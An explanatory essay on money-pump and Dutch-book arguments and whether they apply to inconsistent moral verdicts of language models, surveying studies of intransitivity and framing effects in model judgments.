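# Do money-pump arguments apply to the moral verdicts of AI models?

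## What is a money pump, and what does the argument assume?

A money pump is a set of offers through which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free. Decision theorists, the philosophers and economists who study rational choice, use money pumps to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational. Their main target is cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Someone with these preferences who holds A will swap it for C, swap C for B, and then pay a little to swap B for A.

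Researchers have recently found circles of this kind, along with other conflicts, in the answers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of those answers are moral verdicts, which are stated judgments that an act is permissible, wrong, or worse than another act. This raises the question of whether someone can exploit a model because its moral verdicts conflict.

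*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song et al., 2026) gives an example of conflicting moral verdicts. Suppose a model is helping to choose a target in a military operation. Three targets serve the operation equally well and differ only in the moral damage. Attacking Target A makes civilians watch enemy soldiers die, attacking B wrecks allies' tanks, and attacking C destroys an important religious site. The model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, with a respectable reason each time. No scale of wrongness can fit all three judgments. They violate transitivity, the requirement that anyone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C.

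The three targets are an invented case, and Wasson and colleagues mention the money pump only in a footnote. The philosopher Simon Goldstein goes further in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*. He argues that any system that works by predicting the next word will show intransitive preferences, so an exploiter can pump it for money. He also suggests that humanity might one day use money pumps to strip a dangerous AI of its resources. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) reports a similar claim by Chadwick and colleagues (2025), that intransitive preferences in language models are directly exploitable.

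A money pump exploits an agent through its preferences and trades, but a verdict that one act is worse than another is not by itself a preference or a trade. Whether the inference holds depends on what must be true of the victim for a money pump to work, which philosophers have worked out in some detail for humans.

### The dean's three contracts

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with a story set in 1955. A university has offered a candidate a full professorship at $5,000 a year (contract A). Two more contracts are on the dean's desk: an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate cares about both prestige and money. She prefers A to B and B to C, because an extra $500 does not make up for the prestige lost by dropping one rank. But she prefers C to A, because an extra $1,000 does make up for dropping two ranks.

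The dean has heard about these preferences. He hints that she could have C for a bribe, and she pays him $20 to exchange A for C. She pays another $20 to exchange C for B, and a third $20 to exchange B for A, the contract she started with. She has now lost $60, and the dean is offering her C again.

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first version of this example in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. Edwards, Lindman and Phillips introduced the name "money pump" ten years later. Gustafsson doubts that Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes had exploitation in mind. They may only have wanted to show that someone with cyclic preferences would regret any choice among the three contracts, since she always likes another one better.

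Preferences can form a cycle even when each comparison is sensible. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who prefers the less sugary cup whenever she tastes no difference. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and there she prefers the sweeter cup. She therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. The same can happen to an agent that judges options on three criteria and prefers whichever option wins on two of them, including when the criteria are moral principles.

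The dean collects more than one payment, but one is enough for the argument. Later versions make the first two trades free and charge only for the last. The victim then ends up with a souring of A, which is a copy of A that is slightly worse in one respect she cares about, such as the same job minus $20.

### How foresight stops the dean

The candidate in the story treats each offer as if it were her last. Gustafsson concedes that this makes the argument a poor one, because the dean then profits from knowing something she doesn't, and losing to a better-informed opponent doesn't show that she is irrational. So suppose the dean announces all his offers beforehand. She can trade A for C, then C for B, then B for A minus $20, and the offers end as soon as she refuses one.

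The philosopher Frederic Schick pointed out in 1986 that a victim who sees the whole scheme coming can step out of it. The usual way to model this is backward induction, in which the agent works out what it would choose at the last offer, takes that as given, and then moves back one offer at a time. At the last offer the candidate would hold B. She prefers A to B even at a cost of $20, so she would pay. At the offer before it she would hold C, and she now sees that accepting B there means ending up with A minus $20. She prefers C to that, so she would refuse. Her choice at the very start is therefore between C and A. She takes C, refuses the next offer and goes home, having paid nothing, with a contract that she prefers to the one she came for. (If the dean charges $20 at every step, she pays him once, for C, and that is an ordinary purchase.)

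Wlodek Rabinowicz replied in 2000 with a more persistent exploiter, who has exactly three rounds and repeats any refused offer in the next one. Refusing no longer lets the candidate keep what she has, because she will give in later, and she can foresee this. She ends with A minus $20 if she accepts at the start, and with B if she refuses. She prefers A minus $20 to B, so even with full foresight she makes every trade in the cycle and pays.

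A weakness of this version is that, to know what would follow a refusal, the candidate has to trust herself to choose rationally in situations she could reach only by having chosen irrationally. Someone who has just chosen irrationally has some reason to expect to do so again. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, avoids this problem by changing what the victim owns. His customer has a pint of each of three ice creams and cyclic preferences among the flavours, so each swap improves her holdings by her own preferences, whatever she does about the other two swaps. But he has to assume that her preference for one flavour over another stays the same however much ice cream she has, and he says he sees no way to do without this assumption.

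### The Upfront Money Pump

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) presents a pump that needs neither the doubtful trust nor the extra pints. This pump reverses the order of the offers and ends when the victim accepts one, whereas the dean's scheme ended when she refused one.

Suppose the candidate is back in the dean's office with contract A, and the dean again tells her all his offers in advance. First, she can pay him $20 and keep A, and he will make no further offers. If she refuses, he will let her swap A for B for free. If she refuses that too, he will let her swap A for C, also for free, and that is his last offer.

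We can work out her choices by starting with the last offer. At the third offer, she would be choosing between C and A, and she prefers C, so she would swap. Refusing B at the second offer therefore means getting C, and she prefers B to C, so she would take B. Refusing to pay at the first offer therefore means getting B, and she prefers A minus $20 to B, so she pays. If she had refused all three offers, she would have kept A without paying anything.

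Her foresight is what makes her pay. She knows that if she keeps the $20 she will go on to swap A for B, and she would rather be $20 short than hold B. A short-sighted candidate would do better. She would refuse to pay for a contract she already has, turn down B because she prefers A, and then take C and leave with all her money. The dean's original scheme works on an agent who looks at one offer at a time, while the Upfront Money Pump works on one who looks ahead, so anyone who wants to pump a particular agent has to know how that agent chooses.

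The reasoning also avoids the worry about blunders, because it doesn't depend on what the candidate would do after an irrational choice. Suppose refusing the opening offer were rational. Then she would still trust her own judgment when the second offer came. Suppose refusing the second were rational too. Then she would expect to take C at the third, and since she prefers B to C, refusing the second would have been a mistake. So she would take B at the second offer. But she prefers A minus $20 to B, so refusing the opening offer would also have been a mistake, which contradicts the first supposition.

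Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extend the scheme to cycles of any length and show that the loss can be large. If the candidate would always pay one more cent to get the contract she prefers of two neighbours in the cycle, a longer chain of offers built in the same way leads her to pay more than a million dollars at the start to keep what she already had.

### Six premises

The argument leans on several assumptions, and Gustafsson spells them out. In plain words, the ones that matter most are these:

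1. The agent's preferences stay the same from the first offer to the last.
2. When the agent prefers one thing to another, it will give up at least some small amount of something it cares about in order to get it.
3. The agent knows the whole set of offers in advance.
4. What it is rational to choose at any point depends only on what is still available at that point.
5. It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free.
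6. If certain preferences would force an agent into irrationality in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational, even if the situation never arises.

One objection to Premise 1 is that people may change their minds. A candidate who stops preferring C to A partway through loses no more money to the dean. Gustafsson replies that an agent who has to give up its cyclic preferences to keep its money has conceded the point, because the argument is against those preferences. This seems right as a reply about rationality, but it doesn't help the dean, who only wants the $60.

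Money plays no special part in premise 2. The pump can take anything the agent cares about, so long as the agent does care. Gustafsson remarks that if someone does not prefer having more money to having less, there is nothing irrational in her losing it. The premise is there to stop the victim from saying that she would simply never pay. If she really prefers A to B, she prefers it by some margin, and the exploiter can charge less than the margin. (Where the smallest possible payment is still too large, a small *chance* of having to pay will do.)

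Premise 3 excludes losses to somebody with better information. Such a loss may be bad luck, and it proves nothing about the structure of the loser's preferences. The argument therefore needs the premise to show that the victim is irrational, but a swindler doesn't need it to take her money, and he may well prefer a victim who does not know what is coming. Knowing the offers is also not quite enough, because the victim of the Upfront Money Pump has to work out her own later choices and trust the result, at least for situations that she can reach without a mistake.

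According to premise 4, options the agent has passed up should not affect her later choices. Once contract A is no longer available, she is choosing only between the remaining contracts, and it should not matter that she once held A. Defenders of resolute choice reject this premise. They hold that an agent can rationally stick to a plan she has adopted even when her current preferences favour abandoning it.

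Gustafsson singles out premise 5 as the main assumption of money-pump arguments. The premise applies only where the agent knew it could turn down every offer and keep A, but took A minus $20 instead. Ending up with less than one might have had doesn't by itself violate the premise, and it often happens to sensible people.

Premise 6 addresses the obvious objection that nobody ever meets a dean like this one. Gustafsson replies that there is no rational luck, meaning that whether an agent is rational should not depend on whether an exploiter happens to turn up. He acknowledges that, as a result, the argument does not aim to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects, or that being free of them is useful.

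The philosophers' argument starts from a *possible* loss and concludes that the agent is irrational, whereas the claim about language models starts from conflicting verdicts and concludes that someone can exploit the model. Premises 5 and 6 don't support that claim, because they are about what counts as irrational. The claim requires that premises 1 and 2 be true of the model and that somebody be in a position to make the offers.

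The argument also makes two background assumptions. The first is that someone can arrange the options as a sequence of trades. Gustafsson admits that this is a substantial assumption, because some outcomes may not be able to follow one another in the required way. The second is that A is the same outcome each time it comes up. John Broome gives the example of a man who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences form a cycle only if staying at home is the same outcome in both comparisons. One could treat it as two outcomes, because staying at home makes him a coward when the alternative is mountaineering but not when it is Rome. Gustafsson allows this move only where it is rational to care about the difference, because without such a limit one could explain away any cycle.

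*There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI safety is often discussed, objects to treating conclusions of this kind as theorems. A money-pump argument, unlike a theorem, needs substantive assumptions, any of which might be false. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), who defend the method, use a pump that also begins with a payment in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, against people who dislike betting when their evidence is unclear. They acknowledge in a note that the many objections to inferring irrationality from exploitability would still need an answer.

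### Forcing pumps, permitting pumps and Dutch books

The Upfront Money Pump is a forcing money pump, meaning that the candidate's preferences make paying her only rational option. In other pumps, the preferences permit the loss but do not require it. For example, someone may be unable to rank an apple against an orange. She prefers neither, but she is not indifferent, because making the apple slightly worse would not make her prefer the orange. Suppose she has the apple and is offered the orange for it, then a slightly bruised apple for the orange. Her preferences permit each swap, but if she makes both, she ends up with a bruised apple instead of a sound one.

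But nothing makes her do it. She may keep the orange, in which case the exploiter has traded it for an apple he may not have wanted. Gustafsson therefore regards permitting pumps as implausible schemes for making money, although they can still be a problem for the agent. The exploiter can count on his payment only with a forcing pump.

Someone can exploit an agent's probabilities as well as its preferences. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's stated probabilities but together guarantee it a loss. If a forecaster puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60 percent and the chance of no rain also at 60 percent, someone can sell it two tickets for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. The forecaster pays $1.20 and gets back $1 whatever the weather.

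Andrews explains the theorem behind this, which goes back to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. It says that an agent's stated probabilities are safe from every Dutch book if and only if some coherent assignment of probabilities fits them. Sources differ in how they report a failure. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports only whether a Dutch book exists, because multiplying the stakes multiplies the loss. Andrews holds the total stake fixed, which makes the size of the guaranteed profit meaningful (in the rain example, ten cents for each dollar of tickets). Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, computed profits of this kind from models' forecasts about stock returns. They found substantial incoherence, and irrelevant details in the question could increase it tenfold. These are profits an arbitrageur *could* guarantee by betting against the model's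 numbers. Moral verdicts usually come without numbers, so results about forecasts do not automatically apply to them.

### How a language model produces a verdict

A language model takes a text, called its context, and computes how probable each possible next word is. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The context is usually the current conversation. In Goldstein's example, the text is "long explanations of AI are", and a model might give "dull" a probability of 0.4 and "fascinating" and "irrelevant" 0.3 each. The software around the model then picks a word, either by always taking the most probable one or by drawing at random according to the probabilities, as ChatGPT does. The software adds the word to the text, and the computation starts again.

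A model's sampled answers can therefore differ even when the question stays the same. If a model answers "A is worse" seventy times in a hundred, then "the model judges A worse than B" describes a tendency, and a single conversation may well show the opposite verdict.

Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities of the first token directly instead of drawing answers, and they still found that reversing the order in which two wrongs appeared often changed how a model ranked them. So a model's ranking can vary with the context, including parts of it with no moral content, as well as with chance in the drawing. They ran the models without any written reasoning before the answer, and they note that models allowed to elaborate first have reached different conclusions in other studies. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) also suggests that context matters.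 In that study, models compared pairs of items, including people whom a self-driving car might sacrifice, in four wordings and in both orders. Several underlying orderings predicted their choices better than a single ranking did.

Each time the user writes something, the software feeds the whole conversation back to the model, so the model's earlier answers are part of its input. A new conversation normally starts without the old one, unless the operator's software copies something across. Goldstein grants that his results therefore apply mainly to answers given in separate conversations, and that a model might avoid the incoherence within a single one. He suggests that if there is an agent here at all, it may exist only for one conversation and cease to exist when another context replaces that one.

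## In what ways do AI moral verdicts conflict?

A language model's moral verdicts can conflict in at least four ways, and only one of them has the form of a preference cycle.

A cycle needs at least three comparative verdicts, as with the three military targets. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* gives an example from GPT-OSS 20B, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download. The model was asked which of two people a runaway car should hit. It chose to hit a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete, so hitting any one of the three would conflict with one of its verdicts.

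A model can also give opposite verdicts on the same case described in two ways. A man whose girlfriend gets anxious from caffeine asked on Reddit whether he was wrong to question her decision to drink Earl Grey tea. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, put his story to four models, and three answered that nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", those three blamed him instead.

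A verdict on a case can contradict a principle the model endorses. For instance, a model might agree that lying is always wrong and then advise someone to lie to a grieving friend.

Finally, verdicts can differ by chance from one run to the next. DeepSeek V3, one of the four models that judged the tea drinker's boyfriend, judged each dilemma three times with identical wording and changed its verdict on 13 percent of them.

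These conflicts are easy to confuse in practice. If a model chose at random between each pair of three options, its verdicts would form a cycle one time in four. If it tended to pick whichever option came first, it could produce a cycle or a consistent ranking, depending on how the questioner ordered the options in each pair. A test for cycles therefore has to separate the effects of chance and presentation from those of the moral content.

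### Do models rank wrongs?

Wasson and colleagues' experiment used everyday wrongs, each described in one sentence and violating one of seven moral principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. In one pair, a boy lays traps to kill stray cats and a woman sprays graffiti on courthouse steps. The researchers asked the model which situation was morally worse and told it to answer with a number only.

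The researchers assembled six groups of seven wrongs, running from the gravest wrongs to the mildest according to public ratings, and showed the models all 21 pairs from each group in both orders. This gave 60 choice sets of 21 verdicts each across five models: GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. All were queried between January and April 2026. Anthropic's Claude was not included because the method needs next-token probabilities, which Claude does not provide.

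Since each verdict is a probability, it isn't obvious what it would take for the verdicts to form a ranking. Wasson and colleagues used three tests:

- The *weak utility model* requires a single ranking of the seven wrongs such that, in every pair, the model picks the higher-ranked wrong with a probability of at least one half.
- The *high certainty model* requires the same with a probability of at least nine tenths.
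- The *general random utility model* allows many rankings. It supposes that the model draws one of them at random for each question and answers accordingly. The researchers listed all 5,040 possible rankings of seven wrongs and had a computer check whether any mixture of them could reproduce the 21 probabilities.

Allowing a mixture of rankings makes the test harder to pass in some cases. Suppose a model always judges x worse than y and always judges y worse than z, but judges x worse than z only half the time. It passes the weak utility model, because none of these probabilities is below one half. But no mixture of rankings can produce them, because any ranking that makes x worse than y and y worse than z also makes x worse than z.

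Conversely, an AI model can fail the weak utility model even when each of its answers comes from a consistent ranking. Suppose it draws with equal chances from the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy, each listed from worst to best. It will judge x worse than y two times in three, y worse than z two times in three, and z worse than x two times in three. These majority verdicts form a cycle, which the weak utility model rules out.

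The table shows how many choice sets passed each test, out of twelve for each model.

| Model | Weak utility | High certainty | General random utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All models (of 60) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

A pass rate of 36 in 60 is far above chance. Tossing a coin for each of the 21 pairs would produce a ranking about once in 400 tries. But most of the rankings are weak. DeepSeek's verdicts fitted a ranking in nine sets, but in each of those sets the model followed it with less than 90 percent certainty on at least one pair.

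The rankings also depend heavily on which situation comes first. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases (five models at six levels of severity). At the most severe level, Grok's ranking in one order was liberty, physical care, fairness, sanctity, emotional care, authority, loyalty. In the other order it was loyalty, emotional care, authority, sanctity, fairness, physical care, liberty, which is the reverse of the first ranking except for one neighbouring pair. So in 20 of the 21 pairs, Grok chose the situation in the same position both times, even though the situations had swapped places. In one of these pairs, its choice switched between a man who stops his wife from leaving home and an ambassador who jokes about the stupidity of Americans.

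Both of these sets passed the weak utility model, and one even passed the high certainty model. So verdicts can form a ranking even when the AI model has hardly compared the wrongs. Wasson and colleagues themselves say that transitivity is necessary for weighing moral values but not sufficient. Verdicts that stay the same under reordering are not a sign of better judgment either. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), rewarding a model for the quality of its arguments made its verdicts depend less on the order but did not improve its moral judgment.

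### What averaging hides

Researchers often average a model's answers before they analyse them. When Wasson and colleagues averaged the twelve probabilities for each pair of principles, four of the five AI models passed the tests for both the weak utility model and the general random utility model. All four ranked physical care first and loyalty last, as most people had in an earlier study. Gemini's averaged answers passed the test for the general random utility model, although none of its twelve separate sets of answers had.

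Averaging a model's verdicts across two sets can produce a ranking that the model gave in neither. Suppose that in one set a model picks y over x 60 percent of the time and picks each of them over z 90 percent of the time. In the other set, it picks x over each of the other two 90 percent of the time and z over y 60 percent of the time. On average, the model picks x over y 65 percent of the time, y over z 65 percent, and x over z 90 percent. The averaged ranking is therefore xyz, although the model ranked the options yxz in the first set and xzy in the second.

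For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, each model's averaged ranking matches none of the rankings from its separate sets. Wasson and colleagues say the same of GPT-5.2, but this seems to be a mistake, because their detailed results list its averaged ranking at the fourth level of severity, in both orders.

Averaging over the two orders has some value because it cancels out a tendency to pick the first option. But a user sees the options in only one order, and somebody trying to exploit a model would also present them in only one order.

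The experiment has other limits. The probability of a first token may not match what a model would write in a full answer. The method also prevents models from reasoning beforehand, and the researchers leave open whether doing so would make the verdicts more orderly. Each principle had just one example at each level, so a ranking of principles may reflect only those seven sentences. Human raters judged the violation of physical care worse than the violation of loyalty at every level, which could by itself explain why physical care tends to rank higher. This difference in severity doesn't affect the transitivity tests, which check only whether some ranking fits the verdicts.

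### Could the cycles be chance?

Wasson and colleagues avoided random draws by reading the probabilities directly. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* instead put the same comparisons to seven downloadable models repeatedly and tested whether random error around a single ranking could explain the inconsistencies.

Their test uses a strict condition. If a model picks x over y 70 percent of the time and y over z 80 percent of the time, it should pick x over z at least 80 percent of the time, assuming it has one underlying score for each option and adds independent random error. The researchers measured how far the models fell short of this and compared the shortfall with what a single ranking plus chance would produce. The models' shortfall was larger in nearly every combination of model and task, and the models remained significantly intransitive when the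 researchers analyzed one wording and one order at a time.

Chance alone does not explain the inconsistency. But the condition is much stricter than the absence of cycles. A model that picked x over z 60 percent of the time in this example would violate the condition, yet its verdicts would still form a ranking. So the result doesn't measure how often the models' verdicts form cycles.

The pattern also appeared outside morality, when the models compared the populations of American cities, where each comparison has a correct answer. Andrews and Sarkar found that probabilities can conflict too, in stock forecasts. The cause of the inconsistency may therefore have little to do with the difficulty of moral questions.

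*Multiple latent orderings* suggests that a model contains several consistent rankings, absorbed from millions of people who disagree, and that the mixture produces the cycles. This seems to conflict with Wasson and colleagues' finding that a mixture fitted only 13 of 60 sets, but the two studies used different standards. A mixture can predict a model's answers better than a single ranking and still fail to reproduce its probabilities exactly. The mixture in *Multiple latent orderings* also allowed for some random answers.

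### One dilemma told in several ways

The largest body of evidence concerns verdicts that change with how a case is presented. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 dilemmas that people had posted in early 2025 on a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. A separate model rewrote each dilemma in eleven ways. Two reviewers read a hundred of the rewrites and judged that all of them preserved the central conflict. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all since superseded by newer models, then decided who was at fault, giving 129,156 verdicts on the rewritten dilemmas.

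Superficial changes to a dilemma rarely changed the verdict. Removing a sentence, altering a detail such as the weather, or adding an irrelevant remark produced a flip rate (the share of verdicts that changed) of 7.5 percent. These flips could all be noise, because when the models judged the original dilemmas three times, between 4 and 13 percent of dilemmas, depending on the model, did not get the same verdict each time.

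Changing the point of view had a much larger effect, flipping 24.3 percent of verdicts. One version retold the story in the first person without the forum's jargon and flipped 21.3 percent. Another told it in the third person, as something that had happened to "the main person", and flipped 27.3 percent. GPT-4.1's verdicts changed least often and Qwen's most often.

These flips may not all be errors. A confession and an outsider's report may deserve different degrees of trust even when they describe the same events. The researchers also say they fitted their instructions to the form of each version, so the instructions may account for some of the flips.

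That possibility matters because instructions alone can change many verdicts. The researchers took some of the original dilemmas and asked for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it, which changed 22.8 percent of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, where an operator puts standing instructions for a model, changed 22.5 percent. When the researchers gave the dilemma with no instructions, the verdict differed from the original 55 percent of the time. This last figure is less certain, because another model had to infer the verdict from free text, and in about a fifth of cases there was no verdict.

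Flips were 2.7 times as common when the model had first blamed everyone or no one as when it had blamed one side. Dilemmas were also most likely to flip after rewriting if a model's verdicts on them already varied from run to run. So many flips come from close cases, where a small push in either direction can change the verdict. The flips are still not trivial, since 58 percent of them changed whether the narrator was to blame.

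### Principles against cases

There is less evidence on conflicts between models' principles and their judgments about particular cases. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work by Nunes and colleagues, who found gaps between models' abstract principles and their concrete judgments and called these gaps "moral hypocrisy".

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested whether models can stick to one moral theory. For each scenario, they asked three variants of a question and requested answers from the standpoint of deontology (which judges acts by rules), utilitarianism (by their effects on overall well-being) or virtue ethics (by the character of the person acting). An AI system and human annotators turned the answers into logical formulas, such as "lying is forbidden", and the researchers looked for contradictory pairs.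 The contradiction rate ranged from almost zero to 78 percent, depending on the theory and the scenario.

A model shows this conflict when it applies a rule in one answer and breaks it in the next. But the method counts any contradiction between two answers, including one between two verdicts or two descriptions of the facts. The variants also introduced slightly different moral tensions, so some differences between answers may be legitimate. Each scenario had only three pairs of answers to compare, and the models were small (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B).

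### Tests that found more consistency

A different method gives a somewhat better picture of the models. In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) tested 39 models in October 2024 with a technique that economists use to check whether a shopper's purchases are consistent with one another. Each model rated its agreement with five moral statements from 0 to 5, including the statement that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone emotional harm. In each of 160 further rounds, the model had to choose from a list of 100 ready-made sets of five ratings. The lists forced it to trade one rating against another, as a budget forces a shopper to choose between goods.

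A model's choices contradict each other if it picks one set of ratings when a second was within its budget, and later picks the second when the first was clearly within its budget. No stable preference explains both choices. Longer chains of choices, called cycles, can be contradictory in the same way.

Seror compared each model's consistency score with those of 1,000 simulations that picked at random from the same lists. Seven of the 39 models were more consistent than at least 95 percent of the simulations, and two of these were more consistent than 99 percent. If all 39 had chosen at random, we would expect about two to reach the 95 percent mark. The seven include versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5, and Seror concludes that they acted as if guided by approximately stable moral preferences.

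To pass, the seven models only had to be more consistent than chance, and the lowest score among them was about 0.33 on a scale where 1 means free of contradictions. Seror warns that the scores are probably too low, since a list of 100 options might not contain the one a consistent model would have chosen. Even so, 32 of the 39 models fell short of the 95 percent mark.

Llama 3.2 1B, one of the seven, also made choices that differed considerably from its stated principles. It strongly disagreed with all five statements when it could answer freely, but its later choices best fit a nearly neutral view of each.

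Models can be quite consistent in their choices outside morality. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, offered ten Llama models pairs of gambles that psychologists had designed to elicit cyclic preferences in people. They found substantial evidence of intransitivity in only 11 of 600 tests on the 60,000 choices. However, they pooled the two orders of each question before testing. The later experiment on moral wrongs, which all three worked on, showed that pooling can hide a good deal of inconsistency.

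### Do newer models do better?

More capable models seem to have fewer cycles in their preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that stated preferences about possible outcomes become more transitive as models grow in scale. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues let 20 models choose between tasks that they then had to carry out, and found that cycles became rarer as general capability rose. Goldstein is a co-author of that study, and fewer cycles are compatible with his argument as long as some remain. The models range up to GPT-5.4, so the trend covers fairly recent systems. But choosing which task to do is different from judging which of two acts is worse.

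It is less clear whether reasoning before answering helps. van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four models that write out their reasoning first: o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and Claude with extended thinking. The models' overall flip rate was 19.4 percent, only a little below the 22 to 28 percent the researchers found when they rearranged the instructions for ordinary models. When the reasoning included a check of the conclusion every time, the verdicts agreed across all the arrangements in 38 percent of cases, compared with 76 percent when it never did. Checking may not cause the disagreement, since models probably check more often when a dilemma is hard. These four models are also old now.

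*Multiple latent orderings* examined choices about whom a car should sacrifice. Accounting for the choices of two reasoning models took the equivalent of about five separate rankings for DeepSeek-R1 14B and about four for GPT-OSS 20B. Human answers took between two and three, and those of a more recent model, Gemma 4 31B, took only one. The DeepSeek figure is uncertain because the method had trouble recovering five rankings even from artificial data. Still, these results don't suggest that training a model to reason gives it a single moral ranking.

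### How rare are cycles?

Verdicts often change with the order of the options, the point of view or the instructions in every model that researchers have tested for this. They also often vary by chance, though how much depends on the model and its sampling settings. Researchers have found conflicts between a model's general principles and its verdicts on particular cases wherever they have looked, but no study here gives a reliable rate for large, current models.

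Cycles are much rarer, based on a count from the detailed results of Wasson and colleagues. Each choice set has seven wrongs, which form 35 groups of three, so the 60 sets contain 2,100 groups. Only 39 of these, about 2 percent, form a cycle, whereas deciding each comparison by coin toss would produce 25 percent on average. But 24 of the 60 sets contain at least one cycle, so someone who asked a model to compare all seven wrongs in a set would have a fair chance of finding one.

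Few of the cycles survive a change of order. Models gave cyclic verdicts on the same three wrongs in both orders in only four cases. Two of the four, one from GPT-5.2 and one from DeepSeek, involve the same three wrongs: a staff member talks over the mayor's speech, a boy tells a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former general says in public that he would never buy an American product. No one seems to have tested whether cycles like this one would survive a rewording, or a few minutes' reasoning by a current model.

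## Can conflicting verdicts be turned into losing trades?

Conflicting verdicts lead to losing trades only if something connects them to choices and those choices make somebody lose something. We can see what has to be added by trying to build a money pump from the three military targets in Wasson and colleagues' example. The model judges them in a circle: attacking A is worse than attacking B, attacking B is worse than attacking C, and attacking C is worse than attacking A.

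### A pump for the three targets

Suppose the commander plans to attack Target A, and an exploiter tries the dean's original scheme on the model. He offers to change the plan from A to B. The model judges A worse than B, so it accepts. He then offers C in place of B, and the model accepts because it judges B worse than C. Then he offers to change the plan back to A for $20. The model judges C worse than A, so it pays, and the plan is the same as at the start.

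The money-pump story goes wrong at the first offer, because someone can judge A morally worse than B and still choose A. People often do this because A is cheaper or because somebody ordered them to. Wasson and colleagues keep the gap between judgment and choice small in their example by stipulating that the targets are equally useful and differ only in moral damage.

The gap is much wider in their actual experiment. The situations were things a bystander sees other people do, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows or a man forbidding his wife to wear clothes he has not approved. A model's answer could not make either of them happen or stop. In the cycle that GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek both produced, nobody can offer to swap the general's remark about American products for the boy's insult, so there is nothing to trade.

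The second difficulty is that the model holds no target. The plan belongs to the commander, and a model that only produces text can only advise him. If he followed its advice at every step, each change of plan might use up fuel and staff time, but that loss would be his, and it would come from trusting an inconsistent adviser. He can also stop whenever he notices that the advice has brought him back to Target A.

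The $20 is the third difficulty. If the model writes "I accept, and I will pay", no money moves, because it has no account.

*Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) describes the general pattern behind arguments of this kind, which is to judge a state of mind by its "fruits", the choices it leads to. For the three targets, there is nothing to judge in this way until the verdicts lead the model, or someone who relies on it, to make a choice.

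### Wrongness as the cost

A defender of the money-pump argument can reply that the agent need not lose money. Gustafsson requires only that the soured option be worse in some way the agent cares about, and for moral verdicts an obvious way is for the option to be more wrong.

Instead of asking for $20 to go back to Target A, the exploiter can offer an attack on A that also breaks the windows of an empty house nearby. This attack is slightly worse than the original one. But the model judges C worse than A, and if the difference outweighs a few broken windows, it will still recommend switching from C. The exploiter has then led the model from attacking A to attacking A with needless damage.

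This version uses only the kinds of judgments the model already gives, and the model doesn't need to have any money. It still has requirements that the existing evidence doesn't meet.

One requirement is that the model judge C worse than A by a wide enough margin that the broken windows don't reverse the verdict. Wasson and colleagues measured how probable each verdict was, which doesn't show the size of this margin. Someone can be 95 percent sure which of two people is taller when the difference is a centimetre. Similarly, a model might pick C as worse almost every time but change its answer if A did slightly more damage. To find the margin, a researcher would have to add small harms to one side of a comparison until the verdict changed, which Wasson and colleagues did not do.

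The exploiter also needs the model to accept every offer he makes. The weak utility test requires only a bare majority for each preference. If the model has an independent 51 percent chance of accepting each of the three offers, it accepts all three only 13 percent of the time. If the chance is 90 percent, it accepts all three 73 percent of the time. A cycle in the statistics can therefore be a poor guide to what happens in a particular conversation.

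Finally, the original plan must no longer be available when the last offer comes. Suppose instead that the commander shows the model A, B, C, and A with broken windows all at once. The model judges each option worse than some other, so it cannot simply pick the least bad one. For such situations, Gustafsson discusses the Uncovered-Choice Rule, which excludes an option if another available option beats both it and everything it beats. The attack on A with broken windows beats only C, and the plain attack on A beats both of them. The rule therefore excludes the option with needless damage and permits A, B and C.

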